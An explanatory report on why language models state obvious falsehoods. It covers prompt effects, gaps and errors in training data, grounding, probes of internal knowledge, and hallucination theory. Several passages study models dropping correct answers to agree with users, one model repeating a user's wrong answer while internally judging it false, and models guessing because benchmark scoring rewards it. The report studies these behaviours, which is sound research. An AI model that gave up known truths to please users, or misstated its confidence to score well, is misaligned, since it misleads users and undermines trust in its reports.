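# Why a language model might say the sky is purple: missing knowledge or the limits of text-only training

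## The question and the candidate causes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word at a time, what is likely to come next. These models answer questions about law, medicine and history fluently, but they also make mistakes, some of which look absurd because a reader can spot them without any expertise. In this report, a "sky-is-purple error" is an assertion by a model that contradicts a plain fact most people know by perception. The example in the name does not come from a recorded conversation, and current assistants normally answer that the sky is blue.

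An object's colour can be a plain fact even if a few people dispute it. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) describes a test set of 109 kinds of object with a typical colour. The set includes an object only if at least 8 of 11 people named the same colour for it. Even for these objects, individual annotators matched the majority only about 94 percent of the time.

A reader who sees a language model output "the sky is purple" might conclude that it lacked a fact or picked up a wrong one, and that better training text would fix the error. Another might conclude that a system without eyes cannot know colours at all, so a correct "blue" would be no better founded than "purple". Both readings appeared in the comments on *Conversations with GPT-3* (2022), a post about OpenAI's model on the linguistics blog Language Log. GPT-3's replies included the claims that hens lay eggs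 and roosters do not, that only female lions bear young, and that male ducks lay eggs. It repeated the claim about ducks when the blogger pressed the point. One commenter wrote that the exchange sounds like a person who has muddled some facts, but that GPT-3 has no facts to muddle, only knowledge of which strings of words tend to follow which. Another asked why knowing how words relate should not count as knowing about the things they stand for.

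Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, traces doubts that a disembodied program could match human intelligence to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1972, long before GPT-3, and contrasts them with the view that statistical methods will eventually be enough. A 2022 forum comment argues that GPT-3 had access only to "a universe of text", with no space, movement or gravity, so it makes little sense to complain that the model failed to learn some fact about the physical world. Fast Company Middle East compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows on a wall but never the objects that cast them. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues instead that people use language to store experience and facts, so learning from language is already learning about the world, though a purely textual model does stay within a textual reality.

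### From training text to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the preceding words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. This process is called next-word prediction, and it produces answers to questions in the same way as any other text.

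The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large corpus, most of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the word that actually came next more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion such numbers, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced only another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

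Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, then on problems with checkable answers. Much of this training rewards true answers, but it doesn't guarantee them. In one preference dataset, the preferred response includes the false claim that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a "smoothie".

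A toy corpus shows how pretraining alone could lead a model to say the sky is purple without any gap in its knowledge. Suppose that 100 passages contain the words "the sky is", and that 60 continue with "blue", 25 with "grey", 12 with "clear" and 3 with "purple". The three "purple" passages are a description of a sunset, a song and a fantasy novel. A model that matches this corpus perfectly gives the four words probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. If it samples from that distribution, it will produce "purple" about 3 times in 100. A user who draws 100 independent samples has a chance of $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95 percent, of seeing "purple" at least once.

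A setting called temperature also affects how often the odd result appears, without changing what the model learned from the corpus. The usual rule raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ the chance of "purple" falls to about 0.2 percent, at $T = 2$ it rises to nearly 10 percent, and as $T$ approaches zero the output is "blue" every time.

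The toy example leaves out context. A model computes its probabilities from everything that precedes the next word, so a mention of dusk over the desert should raise the probability of "purple", and a direct question about the sky at noon should lower it. Models still tend toward probable text even when the input allows only one right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely one.

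### Five routes to the same sentence

In a prompt-induced error, the wording or setting of the prompt leads a model to give a false answer although it can give the true one. The 3-in-100 "purple" is an error of this kind, since song lyrics can follow a bare fragment as readily as facts. More commonly, the question assumes the falsehood, as when a user types "Why is the sky purple?" and gets a fluent account of scattered light. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) examined this kind of failure, using 3,456 multiple-choice questions to check whether models could recognise the false claims when asked about them directly. Knowing the facts was not enough for models to handle questions that assumed the false claims. Grammar alone can have a similar effect. MIT describes how a model might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", because the words follow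 the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

The same mechanism makes some correct answers weak evidence. *Covenant-72B* (2026) includes a language model's reply to the question of why the sky is blue during the day but red at sunset. The reply explains a blue sky, but the question had already stated the colour.

A missing-information error occurs when the training data did not supply a fact, or supplied it too rarely for the model to learn it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses $K_{\text{world}}$ for the set of all factual propositions and $K_{\text{train}}$ for those present in the training data. The missing facts are those in $K_{\text{world}}$ but not in $K_{\text{train}}$. A model trained only on tax law and chess would have no information about the sky, yet it would still assign a probability to every colour word and could sample "purple". This explanation is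 hard to believe for a model trained on the real web, where people often write "blue sky". It is much more plausible for obscure facts, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of causes of model error, singles out knowledge that appears infrequently in the training data.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that models trained only on true data still produce falsehoods, because more dominant knowledge suppresses less common knowledge. GPT-3's claim that male ducks lay eggs may be an example. People often write that ducks lay eggs, which is true enough for ordinary purposes, but they rarely write that males don't.

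In a false-text error, the model has learned its answer from false statements. If 60 of the 100 passages in the toy corpus instead sincerely stated that the sky is purple, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would repeat the claim 60 times in 100. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists unverified claims, deliberate misinformation and satire read as fact among the contents of web text, and uses a noise rate, $\eta$, for the fraction of training examples that contain errors. Reducing $\eta$ to zero would remove false-text errors by definition, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers' training objectives would produce other errors even with error-free data.

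A source-weighing error differs from a false-text error in that the corpus holds enough evidence to show which answer is true. Suppose the 60 "purple" passages are copies of one satirical page, and the other 40 are independent reports of a blue sky from weather services, textbooks and diaries. A careful person who read all 100 would settle on blue. A model that matches the counts will favour purple, because it has given the unreliable text too much weight. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that pretraining has no built-in step that separates truth from falsehood. Developers can add one, and often do. Jurafsky and Martin mention the removal of duplicate pages as a routine filter. In this example it would leave one "purple" passage against 40 "blue" ones, and the model's chance of saying "purple" would fall to about 2.4 percent.

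The remaining candidate is the limits of text. On this view, written language, however complete, truthful and well weighed, cannot teach what seeing teaches, because it provides no grounding, meaning no connection between words and the things they refer to. The closest recorded example is in a talk, *Grounding word representations in the visual world* (Baroni, 2015), which includes a slide of colours that a text-only system assigned. The slide lists the sky as green, gold as purple and violins as blue. Systems of this type represent each word as a long list of numbers that reflects which words appear near it, then look for the colour word with the most similar list, rather than predicting the next word. "Sky" might end up near "green" because landscape writing often uses both.

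### When a missing fact looks like a limit of text

Baroni cites an experiment that measured this failure. In *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*, Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012) had each system rank 11 basic colour words for 52 nouns with an obvious colour, such as crow and grass. The best text-only system ranked the right colour first for 13 nouns, compared with about 5 expected from random guessing. A system built on colour information from images got 27 right. So far the result favours the second reader, who thinks that learning colours requires vision.

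The system with the top score, however, analysed no images. It used only the words that players of an online labelling game had typed while looking at pictures, and recorded which words went with which picture. It got 37 of the 52 right. Bruni and colleagues also mention promising early results from counting how often a colour adjective and a noun occur together. They dropped this approach because it cannot generalise to pairs absent from the text. Both results suggest that words can carry a good deal of colour information, and that the failing systems did badly partly because ordinary prose leaves some of it out and partly because their method was poor at extracting the rest.

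"Gap in knowledge" and "limit of text" can both partly explain the same error. Few people write that a violin is brown, because their readers already know it. This mismatch between how often something is true and how often people write that it is true is called reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers give only as much information as the occasion requires, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds it in collections of captioned images too. If a model gets the violin's color wrong for this reason, it is missing a fact because of how people use written language.

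The two explanations still imply different remedies. If the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, enough sentences about brown violins should correct it, but if text is limited in principle, some deficit should remain. This is one of the more tractable parts of the dispute because it can be tested by experiment. It is harder to say what the deficit would be once all the model's answers are correct.

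*What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?* (2026) explains that sunlight scattered by the air contains more violet light than blue. People see the sky as blue because a mixture of pure blue and white light can excite the eye's colour receptors exactly as skylight does, while no mixture of violet and white can. For many other species, the matching wavelength may fall anywhere between 400 and 500 nanometres. A model that had learned the physics of scattering but nothing about human eyes could therefore reason from true premises to the conclusion that the sky is violet, which is close to purple. To answer correctly, it would need a premise about human eyes, which text can supply, rather than eyes of its own. The reply in *Covenant-72B* includes such a premise, that human eyes are more sensitive to blue than to violet.

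## When the model has the answer and says something else

When a model gets a fact wrong because of the prompt but can state it when prompted differently, the error doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training text or that text is insufficient for learning it. Drawing either conclusion from an absurd output requires ruling out the prompt as the cause first. People were already arguing about how to do so in 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3.

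### The sun has one eye

In 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published a blog post titled *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began with the default prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five ordinary questions and their correct answers. GPT-3 then correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that the sun has one eye, that a blade of grass has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

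Every question in Lacker's prompt had a direct answer, so a program that continues the pattern will produce another direct answer. Lacker himself noted that the prompt contained no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt could change the results drastically. GPT-3 also said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. The prompt is harder to blame for this mistake, because the question makes sense and GPT-3 got four similar comparisons right. Lacker guessed that no web page compares the weights of toasters and pencils. If so, the mistake came from missing information.

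Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a different prompt, which described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense. A follow-up post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested an expanded version. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including how many eyes a foot has, and still answered that a chicken has two eyes. GPT-3 could therefore distinguish many absurd questions from sensible ones, but nothing in Lacker's prompt had called for it to do so.

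The new prompt also caused errors. GPT-3 at first dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both example questions beginning with "how" were nonsense. The tester fixed this by adding two sensible "how" questions. When allowed to reject nonsense, GPT-3 still answered that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. These errors are closer to calling the sky purple than its answer about the sun's eye is, since the questions make sense and most people can picture the answer. Another prompt might have fixed them too. As the post points out, a good answer can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something, but a bad one can't prove that it doesn't.

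GPT-3 also rejected 5 of 10 meaningful questions that it had no way to answer, such as what a certain executive's email password is. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating familiar questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He took a later version of the prompt from the forum LessWrong and added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions whose answers GPT-3 didn't have.

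Davis's suspicion was partly right. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's licence. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis concluded from this small sample that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance, but not reliably.

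Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the same questions with the earlier prompt, which did not offer "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the questions that had drawn "I don't know", so for those questions the prompt determined whether it professed ignorance or said something false. But "I don't know" is weak evidence that GPT-3 hadn't learned an answer, since it's hard to believe that it couldn't have answered the tomato question.

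*How "honest" is GPT-3?* (abramdemski, 2020) explains that GPT-3 could know an answer and say something else because OpenAI had trained it to imitate people, not to report what it had learned about the world. The post discusses a conversation in which GPT-3 made bad puns and explained them badly. It may not have understood puns, or it may have understood them well and been imitating a person who explains jokes poorly. One way to check is to ask it to explain puns that people wrote. The writer Gwern tried this, and GPT-3 failed at most of them, which suggests that it lacked the ability and was not just imitating someone who did.

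### Small changes of wording

The GPT-3 exchange relied on a few dozen questions, while *Reliability Check* (Khatun and Brown, 2023) tested a later version of GPT-3 on 1,268 statements, each in four wordings. The plainest wording gave the statement and asked "Is this true?" Another began "I think" and ended by asking whether the user was right. The researchers forced the model to reply with a single "yes" or "no", then separately let it answer in full.

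Changing the plain wording to "I think" reversed the model's one-word answer for 124 of the 1,268 statements. Khatun and Brown's counts don't fit flattery well as an explanation, although they describe the replies to "I think" as very agreeable. About half of the statements had a known truth value, and errors on these fell from 95 with the plain wording to 75 with "I think". A model that simply agreed more often would have made more errors on common misconceptions, which are mostly false, and fewer on plain facts, which are mostly true. Instead, errors on misconceptions fell from 29 to 21, and errors on facts rose from 7 to 19.

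The format of the answer mattered too. Given the statement that Earth is the only known planet to support life, the model gave the one-word answer "no" with all four wordings. In three of the four full replies, it said the statement was true. Someone who saw only the one-word answers would have concluded that the model didn't know this basic fact.

False statements earlier in the prompt can also lead a model to give a false answer. In *Early Results*, a blogger gave GPT-4 up to 1,024 false sums, such as "6+3=10", followed by an unfinished one. Although GPT-4 had learned to add, it sometimes completed the last sum incorrectly. The share of wrong completions rose as the number of false sums grew from 0 to 32, fell for a while, then rose again, but it never exceeded 38 out of 100. The blogger found this hard to reconcile with the theory that a model works out what kind of source it is reading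 and continues in the same manner, which would mean adding another false sum.

A model can also fail to give a correct answer it has when the wording changes what the question is about. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could acknowledge that someone holds a false belief in *Belief in the Machine*. If a user says "I believe the sky is purple" and asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. The 15 models confirmed a third person's false belief 80.7 percent of the time, but the user's own false belief only 54.4 percent of the time.

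The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. When the user's belief was false, accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to 64.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ignorance of the facts is an unlikely cause, since the newest models in the study scored above 90 percent at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*. A model may instead be responding to the false claim when the question is about the user. This is nearly the opposite of flattery, and a test that counted only agreement would miss it.

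### When the user insists

A user can also get a model to abandon a correct answer it has already given. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model adopts the user's view at the expense of the truth. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated objecting to the answer from naming a different one, which such a user normally does at the same time. After a model answered a short factual question, the next message only objected, only supplied an answer, or did both.

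Replies changed mainly because the message suggested an answer. Many correct replies became wrong when the message suggested a plausible wrong answer, and many wrong replies became right when it suggested the right one. In both cases, it made little difference whether the message also said the model was wrong. An objection that suggested no alternative made replies less stable but didn't shift them toward any particular answer.

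Tran also had one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether its current answer was true. When it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the probability it assigned to "true" fell by 0.85 on average. It was repeating the user's answer while rating it as probably false. If a user talks a model into saying the sky is purple, the model may still have the information that the sky is blue.

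Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured what happens when the user offers no alternative at all and merely doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" The test used multiple-choice questions and small open models. With room for a full reply, three of the models changed between 13 and 20 percent of their right answers to wrong ones on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They also corrected between 34 and 43 percent of their wrong answers. Lee gives a simple formula for the net change in accuracy:

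$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the model got right at first, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $k$ is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B, $a$ was 0.66, $c$ was 0.432 and $k$ was 0.136, so the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited the same model to very short replies, $c$ was only 0.123, and accuracy fell slightly.

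The formula gives a worse result for plain facts. If a model almost always gets the colour of the sky right, $a$ is close to 1, so doubt has almost nothing to correct and can only do harm. The harm may be small, because the same model abandoned just 3.6 percent of its right answers on an easier set of science questions. But on MMLU it abandoned 11.3 percent of even those right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

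These rates may not hold for the largest commercial assistants, since Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) finds the same kind of error in three Chinese models, which gave wrong answers that matched a false belief the user had stated. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic raised the share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points.

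It isn't always clear whether a model has agreed with a false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes replies that mix a correction with affirmative phrases and hedging. A test that gives each reply a single label may count these as corrections, although a user could read one and still believe the false statement.

### Ignorance or error

These results suggest asking a question in several ways to see whether the right answer ever appears. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, made this a systematic procedure, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two standard sets of factual questions. Each model first answered every question six times after a neutral prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classified the case as ignorance. If it was right all six times, they counted the fact as known, and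 they set aside the cases in between.

They then asked the known questions again in four altered settings. The mildest added an instruction to be factual and precise, along with one worked example. Another described a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and included some typos. The harshest placed three questions with false answers before the real one. The models got wrong between 4 and 24 percent of the questions they had just answered correctly six times in a row. Even with the instruction to be factual, they got 4 to 12 percent wrong. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but changed its answer to the Pacific after being told to be accurate.

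When the researchers added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models recovered the right answer in 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, but in only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors caused by ignorance. Some of the recovery on known facts may have little to do with the instruction's content. The researchers had selected known facts on which one particular prompt failed, so almost any change of prompt could bring some of them back, and they report that other phrasings worked just as well. The two kinds of error still differ, because no change of phrasing did much for ignorance.

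The models also failed on largely different questions. Among the facts that two models both knew, the sets of facts each got wrong had an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. So one model's failure on a question may be a poor predictor of whether another model will fail on it, even if both have learned the answer.

Six correct answers are good evidence that a model has learned a fact, but six wrong ones are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because it may have stored the fact in a form that ordinary questions fail to bring out. To check for this, researchers have to examine something other than the model's answers.

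### Probes for truth

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build one for truth, they collect questions with both right and wrong answers, run each pair through the model, and record the activations at one layer of the network. They then fit a formula such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

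where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the weights so that $p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model itself doesn't change. Finally, the researchers apply the probe to questions that it has not seen. If it still separates right from wrong, the activations carry some information that goes along with correctness.

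In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model will generate the answer, or it can come from a probe of the model's internal states. If the probe ranks the answers better than every external method, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

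One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, and pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly. Its judgments of whether each answer was true or false ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

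The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models each generated 1,000 answers to every question. On average, the probe found 40 percent more knowledge than the best outside method, from 14 percent more for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent more for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count gave 7.2 percent. Anyone relying on repeated questioning would have concluded that the model didn't know the answer in all of these cases.

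The probe ranked true answers first even when the model never produced them, which is evidence that it wasn't just picking out likely answers. It could have learned to do that, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on right answers that the model gave by default and on wrong answers that they drew at a high temperature. The probe may still have relied on some other property that usually accompanies a right answer. The facts were also much more obscure than the colour of the sky, so the 9 percent can't be used to estimate how often a model encodes a fact everyone knows but gives a different answer.

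Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling a learned association, regardless of whether the result is true. A falsehood that rests on a strong association can therefore produce activations much like those for a fact. If a model produced "purple" because descriptions of dusk often put that word next to "sky", a truth probe might well score it as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

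Tran found a related problem with a probe trained on a model's first answers and left unchanged as the conversation continued. If the probe measured truth, its score should rise only when an answer became correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the user simply asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. On that model, the probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. Tran found some support for this in Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

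A probe that scores "the sky is blue" above "the sky is purple" may therefore be detecting only that the first phrase is more common. Better test cases, such as popular misconceptions or true statements that people seldom write, separate truth from familiarity. The same caution applies when researchers use probes to check whether a model has absorbed a false claim they deliberately trained into it. For something as ordinary as the colour of the sky, Simhi and colleagues' first step is probably more informative than a probe. If a model answers "blue" to a neutral question six times out of six, a missing fact is very unlikely to explain why it says "purple" elsewhere.

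## When the information is missing

If no neutral wording brings out the right answer, the model may never have learned the fact. The fact may be absent from the training data, as most people's birthdays are. It may be newer than the data. If a town paints its red water tower green after developers have collected the data, a model may go on calling the tower red. Or the fact may appear on so few pages that the model doesn't learn it.

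A model with an outdated fact tends to repeat it, while a model with no information may give a different answer each time it is asked. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this second behavior confabulation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

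### Why true text still leads to guesses

The same paper argues that pretraining leads to guesses like these even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to sort are valid and appear as often as they do in the corpus. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. To use a language model as the sorter, one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The result is

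$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the corpus and how often the model generates them.

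To see why the result holds, suppose the model gives very low probabilities to a group of true birthday statements that make up a fifth of the corpus. If it is calibrated, about a fifth of its output must also be low-probability statements. But each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus. If raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted statements together would improve the match, training will push the model to do so. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though later training can undo this.

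A second theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that contain the corpus's only answer to a question.

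A corpus of 100 million birthday statements might give the birthdays of 8 million people ten times each and those of another 20 million people once each, for a singleton rate of 20 percent. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model must get at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong. The paper's figure for this example, at least 20 percent, leaves out these corrections, which are larger in a smaller corpus. At the same singleton rate, the minimum is below 8 percent with a million statements, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero.

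The 20 percent is a share of statements, not of people, 71 percent of whom appear only once in this corpus. The singleton rate matters because it estimates, by a method Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next question will be about someone the corpus never mentions. A model could memorise all 28 million birthdays and still have to guess the others. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for errors about absent facts, and doesn't imply that the model forgets facts it has read once. Any failure to remember rare facts would add errors beyond that minimum.

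The proof assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another, that the corpus contains no errors, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the corpus. The paper predicts higher error rates when the last two assumptions fail, but doesn't prove this.

The calibration condition also means the theorem doesn't show that every language model must make things up. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it matches the corpus badly, so its $\delta$ is large.

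Some absurd errors occur even when no facts are missing. In the paper's ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. The paper classifies this as a fault of the model, which may process the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek's R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably.

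### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the standard tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right and loses $L$ points for an error. Its expected score from guessing is

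$$p - (1-p)L$$

while "I don't know" earns zero. At 30 percent confidence with no penalty, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so the model should guess. With a penalty of 1, the expected score is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and with a penalty of 3 it is $-1.8$. In general, guessing pays only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$, which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The post *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI published alongside the paper, shows how this can affect a ranking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher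 on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

The incentive can also enter training directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites GSM8K, a benchmark of maths problems that developers also use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. A response without the right number gets no reward, so admitting ignorance is scored no better than giving a wrong answer.

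According to the same source, the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while a blind guess at a birthday earns less than 0.003. Such a small reward seems unlikely to explain much of the guessing about birthdays, though a model may carry over a habit it learned on questions where guessing earns more points.

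Kalai and his coauthors argue that models give false answers because they can't retrieve the fact and because developers reward them for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a more serious limitation of their analysis, which is that it doesn't measure the two causes separately. The paper proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally able to answer both kinds of question, but an honest response to each would be different.

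Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment in which the researchers gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

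Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every level of credit. When abstaining earned nothing, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers.

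The choice of scoring can therefore make a useful safeguard look harmful. Nobody trained a model under the new rules, so this result doesn't show that scoring caused the guessing. Another result suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. The models may have misjudged what they knew, or training may have left them with a habit of answering that the instructions couldn't override.

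Penalising errors during training could cause its own problems. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse in reinforcement learning when the model can also abstain. If a model declines every question, all its attempts earn the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce.

Kalai and colleagues don't expect greater accuracy to solve the problem, even with web search, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. To avoid guessing, a model would have to recognise those questions and say that it can't answer them.

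### Facts on few pages

The theorem doesn't establish how often a model must read a fact to remember it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied this in the models of the time in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question in two standard sets, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got 25 percent of trivia questions right when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

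These counts overstate how often the corpus contained the answer. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents had enough information to answer the question. Of ten matching documents, only about three might state the fact.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. They then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but changed little on those with few, which the model had already answered badly. This is good evidence that the number of matching documents affects accuracy and isn't just correlated with it.

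Accuracy improved slowly as models got larger. Kandpal and colleagues' estimates of the number of parameters needed for good accuracy on rare facts ranged from a quadrillion to more than a quintillion. They extrapolated these figures far beyond the models they tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's systems will perform. Giving the models a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer worked much better, especially for rare facts, which suggests that the models could use the information but hadn't stored it.

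Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts appeared in the training data. As the share of facts that appeared only once grew, the rate of false output rose from about zero in a nearly straight line, as the theorem predicts. They also tested the calibration condition by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus. This made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false output.

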